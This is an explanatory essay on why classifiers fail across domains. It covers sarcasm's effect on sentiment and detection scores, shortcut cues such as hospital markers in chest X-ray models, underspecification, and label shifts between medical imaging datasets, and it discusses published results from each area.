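People often detect sarcasm from cues that a text classifier never receives, such as tone of voice. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* that "Yeah, right" can be agreement or dismissal, depending on context and intonation. A post has no intonation, though an emoji or a hashtag can partly replace it.

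Sarcasm also depends on shared context. In one of Jang and Frassinelli's scenarios, a friend called Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday, although you don't own any plants. One participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." Without the scenario, the reply reads like a sincere plan.

An author's earlier tweets can also help a model detect sarcasm. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy used 27,177 tweets and counted a tweet as sarcastic if its author had added a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which they removed before training. One of their models received only the author's earlier tweets, not the tweet it had to classify. Its F1 score was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for a model that received only the tweet. The higher score may come partly from recognising the kind of account that uses such hashtags, rather than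 the sarcasm in a particular tweet.

The same approach did much worse on a second collection, which readers had labelled. The best history-only model scored 0.55, and the tweet-only model scored 0.71. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled that collection by hashtag, the history-only model's score rose to 0.83. The test set had only 62 tweets, but the difference is large. An author's history seems to be much more useful for predicting when they intend sarcasm than when strangers will notice it.

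Sometimes the cue is in the text but missing from the training data. *The Register Gap* (2026), a study of Nigerian public discourse, explains that a switch from Standard English to Pidgin can itself mark sarcasm. English-only collections don't include such switches.

### Sarcastic tweets in an ordinary test

*SemEval-2014 Task 9* measured how sarcasm affects sentiment scores. Teams trained their systems on ordinary tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The organisers then mixed sarcastic tweets and sentences from the blogging site LiveJournal into the test without marking them, so the teams couldn't treat them separately. The score is the average F1 for the positive and negative classes, as a percentage.

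| System | Ordinary tweets | Sarcastic tweets | Blog sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamX (winner) | 70.96 | 56.50 | 69.44 |
| coooolll (runner-up) | 70.14 | 46.66 | 72.90 |
| NRC-Canada (best on sarcasm) | 69.85 | 58.16 | 74.84 |
| Always "positive" | 34.6 | 27.7 | 27.2 |

All but one of the 50 submissions scored lower on sarcastic tweets than on ordinary ones, the winner by about 14 points and the runner-up by about 23. The top systems did about as well on blog sentences as on ordinary tweets, or better, even though the blog sentences came from another website. Sarcasm in tweets therefore lowered their scores more than the change of website did.

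The size of the loss is uncertain because all 50 submissions were tested on the same sarcastic tweets, and there were only 86 of them. Negative tweets also made up 47% of the sarcastic set but 11% of the ordinary one, and F1 depends on the mix of labels.

The labels may also be unreliable. Rosenthal and colleagues expected sarcasm to reverse a tweet's polarity, but annotators labelled 33 of the 86 tweets positive, 40 negative and 13 neutral. The annotators worked without the #sarcasm hashtag, so they may have taken some sarcastic complaints literally. If they did, a system that made the same mistake would have been scored as correct.

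### How a good average hides the failure

A company that looks only at total accuracy may not notice a problem with sarcasm. If a share $s$ of posts is sarcastic, total accuracy is

$$a = (1-s)\,a_{\text{literal}} + s\,a_{\text{sarcastic}}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels posts as positive or negative, and gets 94% of literal posts and 40% of sarcastic ones right. If 1% of posts are sarcastic, its total accuracy is 0.99 × 94% + 0.01 × 40% = 93.5%. If 10% are, it is 0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 40% = 88.6%. A 10% share is realistic, since Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier work that puts the usual share at 8% to 12%. Total accuracy falls by only about 5 points when sarcasm becomes ten times as common, even though the classifier gets most sarcastic posts wrong.

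Out of 1,000 posts, 100 of them sarcastic, the classifier mislabels 60 of the sarcastic posts and 54 of the 900 literal ones, so a tenth of the posts causes more than half of the errors. The errors on sarcastic posts also tend to go in the same direction. If all the sarcastic posts are complaints, the classifier counts 60 complaints as praise, whereas its mistakes on literal posts can partly cancel out. Sarcasm probably becomes more common when customers are annoyed, which would make the company's figures least reliable when it most needs them.

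Overall accuracy can't show which posts a classifier gets wrong. An accuracy of 88.6% could also mean that the classifier is right about 88.6% of both literal and sarcastic posts. A test on reviews also gives developers little reason to fix errors on sarcasm. If 1% of the reviews are sarcastic, raising accuracy on them from 40% to 100% adds only 0.6 points to overall accuracy. The social media comments in *BESSTIE* were sarcastic far more often than its reviews, so the same weakness would reduce overall accuracy more there.

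### Detectors that learn one kind of sarcasm

An obvious remedy is to train a separate model to detect sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli tested whether such detectors work outside the collection they were trained on. They fine-tuned three pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) on each of four collections and tested them on all four. Half of the texts in each were sarcastic, so random guessing would score about 0.5. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, had its best result on posts from online debates:

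| Test collection | Who supplied the labels | Typical style | F-score of RoBERTa trained on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online debates | readers | aggressive | 0.80 |
| Tweets | authors | self-mocking or cynical | 0.54 |
| Simulated conversations | authors and readers | friendly mockery | 0.47–0.53 |
| Television comedies | viewers | comic, friendly mockery | 0.39–0.49 |

The ranges come from testing with different labels, and with or without the preceding context. A detector that seemed good on debates performed close to chance on all the other data.

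Results in the other direction are harder to interpret. RoBERTa scored only 0.42 when trained and tested on tweets, and 0.44 when trained and tested on television dialogue. It had not learned the task in either case, so its low scores on other collections are weak evidence about transfer. Models trained on the simulated conversations transferred best overall, but RoBERTa still scored only 0.42 to 0.59 on the other collections.

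Jang and Frassinelli attribute much of the loss to differences in style. They examined sarcastic texts that BERT recognised only after training on the same collection. Those from the debates contained many angry words and swear words, while those from the simulated conversations contained words of agreement, such as "OK", and exclamations, such as "oh my god". A detector that associates sarcasm with anger will probably miss sarcastic jokes between friends.

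The collections also differ in length, topic and labelling, so style may not be the main cause. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, came closer to separating these factors. They trained RoBERTa on general sarcasm from debate sites, where it scored 0.80. It scored 0.79 on sarcastic rhetorical questions from the same source and 0.70 on exaggerations, but 0.35 on author-labelled tweets. Changing the form of the sarcasm lowered the score much less than changing the platform and the labelling. Only 14% of those tweets were sarcastic, compared with half of the debate posts, which may also have lowered the score.

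### Whether the author or the reader decides

Writers know what they meant and readers have to infer it, so the two can disagree about which texts are sarcastic. Switching from one source of labels to the other is an annotation shift. For their simulated conversations, Jang and Frassinelli collected 7,040 replies, asked the writers to rate their own sarcasm, and had several other people rate each reply. All three models did better with the readers' labels, by 0.03 to 0.05. This makes sense because readers and models both have to work from the words. The readers' labels may also have been less noisy because each reply had several raters instead of one.

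Adding the scenario to the reply raised scores by at most 0.03, even though a reply such as the one about the shower is hard to recognise as sarcastic without it. The researchers joined the scenario and the reply into one text and trained for two passes over the data, which may not have been enough for the models to learn how the two relate.

Jang and Frassinelli also cite a much larger fall, from 0.75 to 0.33, when earlier detectors were tested on author-labelled tweets. The figures match the average scores in *iSarcasm* for several detectors on older collections and on the new tweets. But they may not measure transfer. Oprea and Magdy released a training set with the new tweets and report one score per detector, even for those they had tested on two older collections. This suggests that they retrained each detector on the new tweets. If so, the fall shows that intended sarcasm is hard to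 detect even after training on it.

An F-score of 0.33 is also only slightly better than the 0.32 a detector would get by calling every tweet sarcastic, since 87 of the 459 test tweets were sarcastic. The best detector scored 0.36. It found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but only 24% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic.

Human readers scored 0.62 on the same tweets. They missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, and 50 of the 111 they thought sarcastic were sincere, according to the people who wrote them. Oprea and Magdy had matched the readers for gender and country to reduce cultural differences, so a more mixed audience might have done worse. If people can't tell what an author meant from the words alone, a text classifier probably can't do so reliably either.

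A later sarcasm-detection competition, *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022), also used texts labelled by the people who wrote them. Abaskohi, Rasouli and colleagues (2022), in *UTNLP at SemEval-2022 Task 6*, tried several kinds of model and ways of generating extra training examples. Their best entry, based on RoBERTa, had an F1 of 0.38 on sarcastic texts, which they later raised to 0.41.

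The correct label depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know what its customers think needs the author's meaning, while a moderator judging whether a post will offend people may need the reader's interpretation. Tweets with a #sarcasm hashtag are a poor substitute for either. Oprea and Magdy found that readers had labelled 58% of the hashtagged tweets in one collection as not sarcastic after the hashtags were removed. None of the sarcastic tweets that users submitted for *iSarcasm* had such a hashtag, so a detector trained on hashtags learns from authors who felt a need to mark their sarcasm.

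### What language models can detect

In 2024, large language models were not clearly better at detecting sarcasm than smaller models trained for the task. For *SarcasmBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven large language models on six datasets. On one set of debate posts, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for RoBERTa. On tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.40 without examples in the prompt and 0.52 with two, compared with 0.64 for RoBERTa.

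But the scores on tweets don't seem comparable. RoBERTa's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 30% of its test tweets were sarcastic, and GPT-4 Turbo's only if about 13% were. Given two examples, GPT-4 Turbo found 90% of the sarcastic tweets and wrongly flagged about 22% of the others. If 30% of the tweets were sarcastic, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.74, well above RoBERTa's score, so the benchmark may have made GPT-4 Turbo look worse than it was.

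According to *RAM-SD* (2026), language models now achieve the best results in sarcasm detection, but their results still depend on the wording of the prompt, and they can miss cultural nuances. *Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) measured such a cultural gap by testing Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 150 sarcastic texts in each of three kinds of English. The model could answer that a text was sarcastic, was not sarcastic, or needed more context. It recognised the sarcasm in 97% of the American texts, 70% of the Australian ones and 59% of the Indian ones. The American texts came from a different collection, so the kind of English may not explain the whole difference.

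The model also made different mistakes on the two sets of texts. It labelled 36 of the Australian texts not sarcastic and returned a request for context on 9. For the Indian texts, it labelled 18 not sarcastic and returned a request for context on 43. Requests for context are the safer error because a company can send those posts to a person. A prompt that took the model through five steps, from the situation to the writer's intention, raised its scores to 94% for Australian English and 91% for Indian English. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a prompt that merely made the model label more texts sarcastic would also have raised the scores. It would have caused false alarms too, which this test couldn't measure.

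### Detecting sarcasm and getting the sentiment right

A model's score for detecting sarcasm does not measure how well it judges sentiment. A model can miss the sarcasm in the laptop tweet and still correctly label it negative. It can also recognise the sarcasm in "Oh no, another free upgrade, my life is so hard" and wrongly label it negative, although the writer is pleased. Song and colleagues report a study in which GPT-4 was roughly as good as people at judging sentiment but still had trouble detecting sarcasm. As the mixture formula shows, this is possible because most texts in a sentiment test are literal.

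Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested whether models could recognise sarcasm and sentiment together. In September 2025, he had 59 low-cost models classify short posts about academic research as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a description of procedure. All the sarcastic posts used words of praise to criticise, so a model that mistook one for sincere praise also got the sentiment wrong.

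On average, the models recognised 52% of the sarcastic posts and at least 93% of the posts in every other category. But a quarter of the models recognised 14% or less of the sarcastic posts, and another quarter recognised more than 92%. Haman also tested models on another 500 sarcastic posts, selected because GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified them. Several versions of Gemini Flash and Llama 4 Maverick classified all 500 correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, classified 4% correctly.

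One of his examples calls a study's robustness "exceptional" because the result holds as long as one particular participant stays in the sample. Only 12 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm, and the other 47 labelled the post as sincere praise. The bag-of-words classifier made the same error on the Sunday tweet, but here the text includes the fact that contradicts the praise. To use that fact, a model needs the background knowledge that a result which depends on one participant is not robust.

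The near-perfect scores apply to clear cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those whose label both models and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed on. This removed ambiguous posts and may have favoured models related to the judges, such as the Gemini Flash versions that came top. The prompt also hinted at sarcasm by listing sarcastic criticism as a possible answer, whereas a classifier limited to "positive" and "negative" gets no such hint. Still, several cheap models from 2025 recognised plain reversals almost every time, and companies can now use newer ones.

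The plain rewrites in *iSarcasm* would allow a more direct test of sentiment classifiers on real tweets. In one tweet, a user sarcastically thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. In the rewrite, the user is angry about being embarrassed in front of a large audience. A company could run its classifier on both versions of each tweet and count how often the labels differ, even if the classifier can't detect sarcasm.

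## Cues that predict the answer only in the training data

A classifier that treats "thanks" as praise has learned what the word usually means, but classifiers also learn cues that have nothing to do with the meaning of the label, such as a mark that one hospital leaves on its X-rays. Researchers call these cues shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other names for the problem, including spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

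### A marker that is right 95% of the time

Training favours whichever cue predicts the labels best, even if it comes from the corner of the image rather than the lungs.

Suppose half the patients at a source hospital have pneumonia. The presence or absence of a shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis for 80% of patients, at this hospital and every other. A metal marker, which staff use mainly on one ward, appears on 95% of images from patients with pneumonia and 5% of images from those without it, so it matches the diagnosis for 95% of patients. At the target hospital, the marker appears on half of the images in each group, so it matches the diagnosis for only 50%.

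| Cues the model uses | Accuracy at the source | Accuracy at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 80% | 80% |
| Marker only | 95% | 50% |
| Both, weighted to suit the source | 95% | 50% |

The last row assumes that the two cues err independently. At the source, the marker multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.95/0.05 = 19, while the shadow multiplies them by 0.80/0.20 = 4. When the cues conflict, the marker outweighs the shadow by 19 to 4, so the model always follows the marker. The shadow affects only the model's confidence, which is 99% when the cues agree and 83% when they conflict. At the target, the cues agree half the time, so the model's average confidence is 91%, although its accuracy is 50%.

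A held-out set from the source has the same link between marker and diagnosis as the training data, so the marker model scores 95% on it and the shadow model scores 80%. This ranking is wrong for the target, and a larger held-out set would only measure the same accuracies more precisely. In a test of 1,000 images, the marker and the diagnosis disagree on about 50, and the marker model gets all of them wrong. But this looks like an ordinary 5% error rate unless somebody sorts the errors by marker.

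### Pneumonia models and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's, probably in part because Mount Sinai's labels also included possible cases.

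A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. The pooled figure can exceed both because AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, including patients from different hospitals. In nearly three quarters of these pairs, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH, so a model could order them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A ranking that ignored the images and put every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

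A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified it for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left or right were a strong cue, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

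This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
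|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on held-out images from the same hospitals. The decline at Indiana is less certain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

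Pooling the hospitals' data may still have helped the model, even though its internal score was misleading. The network trained on all the data from both had an AUC of 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai and 0.725 for one trained only on NIH. This comparison is also uncertain because there were few cases.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network could tell portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. When the researchers checked the images by hand, they found that the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer and that its images had black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could also have used these image differences as a shortcut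 for predicting it.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and negative images from the NIH collection. On X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

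The researchers then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the negative image's odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These examples come from individual images, so they show that the network used the cues but not how often the cues decided its answer.

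DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop in performance. The drop was as large in simpler networks. Many of the positive images came from scientific publications and may have been more likely to show visible disease. The researchers therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

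Domain-adversarial training could not have solved this problem. It trains a model to use features that do not distinguish the two collections. Because one collection contains all the COVID-19 cases, those features could not distinguish COVID-19 either.

Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut, because some work there too. The difference in shoulder position occurred in both datasets, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. Some of the performance that remained in the external test may therefore have come from shortcuts.

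### Corrections that do not carry over

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models that detect disease use age, sex and race as shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on a chest X-ray collection from Boston, varying the task, the training method and other settings, and tested them on five more collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

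A simple classifier could predict patients' demographic group from the disease models' internal features. The models also missed disease more often in some groups than in others, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models whose features predicted the group more accurately tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases the researchers highlight. This pattern is consistent with the models using demographic shortcuts but doesn't prove that they did, because disease may also be harder to see in some groups.

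Several methods reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC. One was domain-adversarial training with the demographic group in place of the domain. But a small gap in Boston didn't reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones at the new sites, and in another 3 the relationship was positive but weak. Overall AUC carried over well, so a hospital that compared only AUCs would not have noticed that the gaps had changed.

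*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a model trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise images with no abnormality. On new Stanford images, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Across 42 combinations of site, task and attribute, choosing the model whose features revealed the least about patients' demographic group led to smaller gaps between groups at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training site.

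### Planted cues and current models

Developers can measure how strongly a model depends on a cue by deliberately adding it to a dataset. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this with networks pretrained on either ImageNet (everyday photographs) or RadImageNet (CT, MRI and ultrasound images). They varied the share of positive training images that contained the cue from 0% to 100%, then tested the networks with the cue on every negative image instead. This test is harsher than the marker example because the cue now points to the wrong answer.

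When networks were tested on finding lung masses in CT scans, a small text tag reduced the AUC from 0.84 to 0.02 after ImageNet pretraining and to 0.22 after RadImageNet. An AUC near zero means the network ranked almost every healthy image above almost every diseased one. Smoothing too slight to see reduced the AUC from 0.70 to 0.01 with ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 with RadImageNet. On ordinary test sets, the two kinds of network did about equally well.

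Pretraining on medical images did not help in every case. When the cue was faint noise in X-rays, both kinds of network relied on it about equally. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest this is because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. The advantage was also smaller when the cue was the patient's sex.

Newer models trained on much more data also rely on shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, and tested four models on the edited images, including the foundation models ElixrB and Ark+. Adding one disease changed every model's scores for other diseases, even unrelated ones. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models had apparently learned that patients with one abnormality often have others.

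Part of the effect may come from the generator, which also produced an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images when the prompt named an unrelated disease. Training a new model on a mix of real and edited images reduced the problem and improved AUC for five of six diseases in external tests. However, each edited image had only one added disease, so the new model learned a milder reverse shortcut and tended to underestimate any second disease.

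Models can answer medical questions about an image without using the image. For *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers selected 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture, then removed the pictures. Most of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it often refused to answer, which was the appropriate response.

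In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical image questions for such cues, including hints in the wording of the answers and text visible in the images. They then built a 1,000-question set with fewer shortcuts. On this set, accuracy was 5.21% without the images and 12.33% with only the answer options. Random guessing among five options would give 20% accuracy, so the low figures probably also reflect refusals or the way the researchers selected questions. They do not show that models ignore images when given them.

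### Star ratings and topic names

Text collections contain similar shortcuts. *#SarcasmDetection is soooo general! Towards a Domain-Independent Approach for Detecting Sarcasm* (Parde and Nielsen, 2017) describes earlier work on classifying Amazon reviews as sarcastic or sincere. A classifier that used the words, punctuation, emoticons, star rating and other features had an F1 of 0.744. With the star rating alone, it scored 0.717. A low rating presumably makes sarcasm more likely, but many sincere complaints also have one star, and the rating isn't part of what makes a text sarcastic. Tweets don't have star ratings, so a detector that depends on them loses most of its evidence when applied to tweets.

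Names can also be cues that predict the answer only in the training data. In the tweets that Parde and Nielsen collected in February and March 2016, "trump" was one of the most common words, but it occurred only once in all the Amazon reviews. If nine out of ten reviews of a faulty phone are complaints, a sentiment classifier can learn to give the phone's name a negative weight. It would then tend to label a post negative because it mentions the phone, even if the manufacturer had since fixed the fault.

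Parde and Nielsen trained a sarcasm detector on tweets and tested it on Amazon reviews, where its F1 was 0.276. Calling every review sarcastic would have scored 0.515. A detector trained on Amazon reviews scored 0.713, and adding the tweets to its training data lowered this to 0.595. The tweets helped only with a method that gives the classifier three copies of each feature: one shared by both domains, one for tweets and one for reviews. A word such as "trump" can then have a large weight for tweets without affecting reviews, while a cue that works in both gets a shared weight. This raised the score to 0.780. The tweets and reviews were also labeled differently, so shortcuts are only part of the reason for the poor transfer.

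### Models that tie at the source

In the hospital example, the marker was the best cue at the source, so any good training procedure would have found it. But suppose the shadow also agreed with the diagnosis for 95% of patients at both hospitals. A model that used only the shadow and a model that used only the marker would then each score 95% at the source, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by their accuracy there. At the target, the shadow model would still score 95%, but the marker model would score 50%.

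In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out source data. These models may behave differently on data from other domains, and the model a developer gets can depend on the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values.

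One test used ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. The new-camera set was small (287 images against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested that its size did not explain the difference. Two of the models had nearly the same calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease) on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

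The effect also appeared in larger experiments. Fifty identically designed networks classified ordinary photographs with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict how well it did on the pixelated ones.

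D'Amour and colleagues trained versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The versions' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. A company that retrains a model with the same data and settings therefore can't assume the new version will work as well in the target domain as the old one, even if both score the same in the source domain.

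### How evaluators find shortcuts

Evaluators who already suspect a cue can sort the labelled test images by it, which would expose the marker model in the hospital example. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cues that have misled medical models, including the hospital, the scanner maker, surgical pen marks on skin, chest drains and left/right markers.

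Evaluators can also check a dataset for cues before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, that property is a potential shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can find only cues that someone has built a detector for.

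Predicting the source from a model's features also works when nobody knows what the cues are. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a test of 20 foundation models on microscope images of tissue from 34 medical centres. Several models' features grouped the images more by centre than by type of tissue. However, the review warns that a model may encode such information without using it. In the hospital example, a network could have features for both the marker and the shadow but give the marker no weight in its final layer.

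Masking gives more direct evidence about a model's answers. Evaluators can cover the suspected cue and see whether accuracy falls, or remove the real evidence and see whether accuracy remains, as with the medical questions. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) generalized the second test in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*. They shuffled the pixels of every X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark, then trained and tested a new model on the shuffled images. On one large X-ray collection, the model trained on normal images had an AUC of 0.85, and the one trained on shuffled images still had 0.63.

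They then subtracted the part of the shuffled score above chance to predict the AUC at another hospital:

$$0.85 - (0.63 - 0.50) = 0.72.$$

The actual AUC on a collection from another hospital was 0.73. Across datasets that also included CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes, source AUC was on average 0.20 above external AUC, while the prediction was 0.04 below it. Individual predictions could be much further off. For one set of heart recordings, the method predicted 0.52 and the actual AUC was 0.70.

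The shuffling test also worked on text. A language model could still predict which patients would return to hospital when the words and letters of their discharge notes were in random order, with an AUC of 0.63 compared with 0.72 for the original notes. A cue that survives shuffling isn't necessarily a shortcut, since disease can make a whole lung look whiter. But models trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of only 0.52 on shuffled data from other sources, so most of what they had learned did not transfer.

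The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to swap the cue and leave the rest of the input alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. The test depends on the edit changing nothing else. Random patches help rule out that the model reacts to any disturbance, but they can't reveal whether an image generator has changed something besides the cue. For text, a company could replace one product name with another in the same post and count how often the sentiment label changes.

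### When the cue carries clinical information

Removing everything that identifies a hospital or a group of patients can remove useful information too. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tried several ways to remove source-related information from the features of chest X-ray models. The method that removed the most source-related information also reduced performance on the medical task the most. The study was small, and its source labels came from how the files were organised rather than from verified hospital names.

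A patient's sex can directly affect disease risk, as in breast cancer. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend matching a model's reliance on such a variable to the variable's causal effect instead of always removing it. This is harder for race, whose effect on disease may be indirect, for example through income, and may differ between places and periods.

Whether a cue is acceptable also depends on what the model is for. Staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so a portable image is evidence of poor health. This cue could help a model that sorts images by how soon a radiologist should read them. But if the radiologist already knows that the patient is bedbound and treats the model's output as independent evidence from the lungs, the radiologist will count the same fact twice.

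Chest drains are a more dangerous cue because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse, which is harder to see. Such a model might pass an external test, since hospitals everywhere use drains, but in an emergency department it could miss patients who have not been treated yet.

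## Labels and base rates that differ between domains

An annotation shift, or change in the labelling procedure, can lower a model's score in the target domain even if the model performs its original task as well as before. It can also raise the score if the new labels are more accurate. A change in prevalence also affects precision and F1, but not AUC.

### Better and worse in Spain

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, start from a puzzle. A model trained on the NIH collection of chest X-rays had these AUCs on new NIH images and on PadChest:

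| Finding | NIH (Maryland) | PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Models usually do best in the domain they trained on, so the gains for pneumonia and consolidation need explaining. One possible cause is errors in the NIH test labels. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the images labelled positive show no disease, and a share $\beta$ of those labelled negative do show it. If the mislabelled images are otherwise typical of their true class, then

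$$\text{measured AUC} = 0.5 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)(\text{true AUC} - 0.5).$$

In an invented example, a model has a true AUC of 0.90 at two hospitals, and all the negative labels are correct. Its measured AUC is 0.74 at the first hospital, where 40% of the positive labels are wrong, and 0.86 at the second, where only 10% are wrong. The model is no better at the second hospital, but fewer of its correct answers count as errors. The real gain could also mean that pneumonia was easier to see in the Spanish images.

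The NIH and PadChest collections got their labels in different ways. A rule-based program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. For PadChest, people labelled 27% of the reports and a neural network labelled the rest. "Infiltration" is also a vague term for an abnormal patch in the lung, so radiologists may use it differently.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a shift in the labels rather than the images. They argue that a change in the images would not explain why some findings transfer well. Their argument is suggestive, but a change in the images can also affect some findings more than others. Lower resolution, for instance, would obscure a small nodule more than a large area of consolidation.

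Better evidence comes from NIH images that other groups relabelled. The new labels agreed poorly with the old ones, and because the images were the same, only the labelling could have caused the disagreement. Cohen and colleagues also found that training on local data worked better than using larger collections from elsewhere. They suggest that the local model may simply be learning local labelling habits, although it also learns from local images.

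In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained one network on several collections, with shared features but separate final weights for each finding in each collection. A penalty pushed the weights for the same finding together across collections. If "pneumonia" meant the same thing everywhere, its weights should have merged easily. The weights for some findings merged more easily than others, which fits the idea that some labels are less consistent across collections. The researchers therefore propose treating a model's output as "NIH pneumonia" instead of pneumonia in general.

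### Labels taken from radiology reports

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, examined labels that software extracts from reports. In one example, the radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and the program labelled the image as pneumonia. Such programs also have trouble with uncertain wording, such as "cannot exclude effusion" (fluid around the lung).

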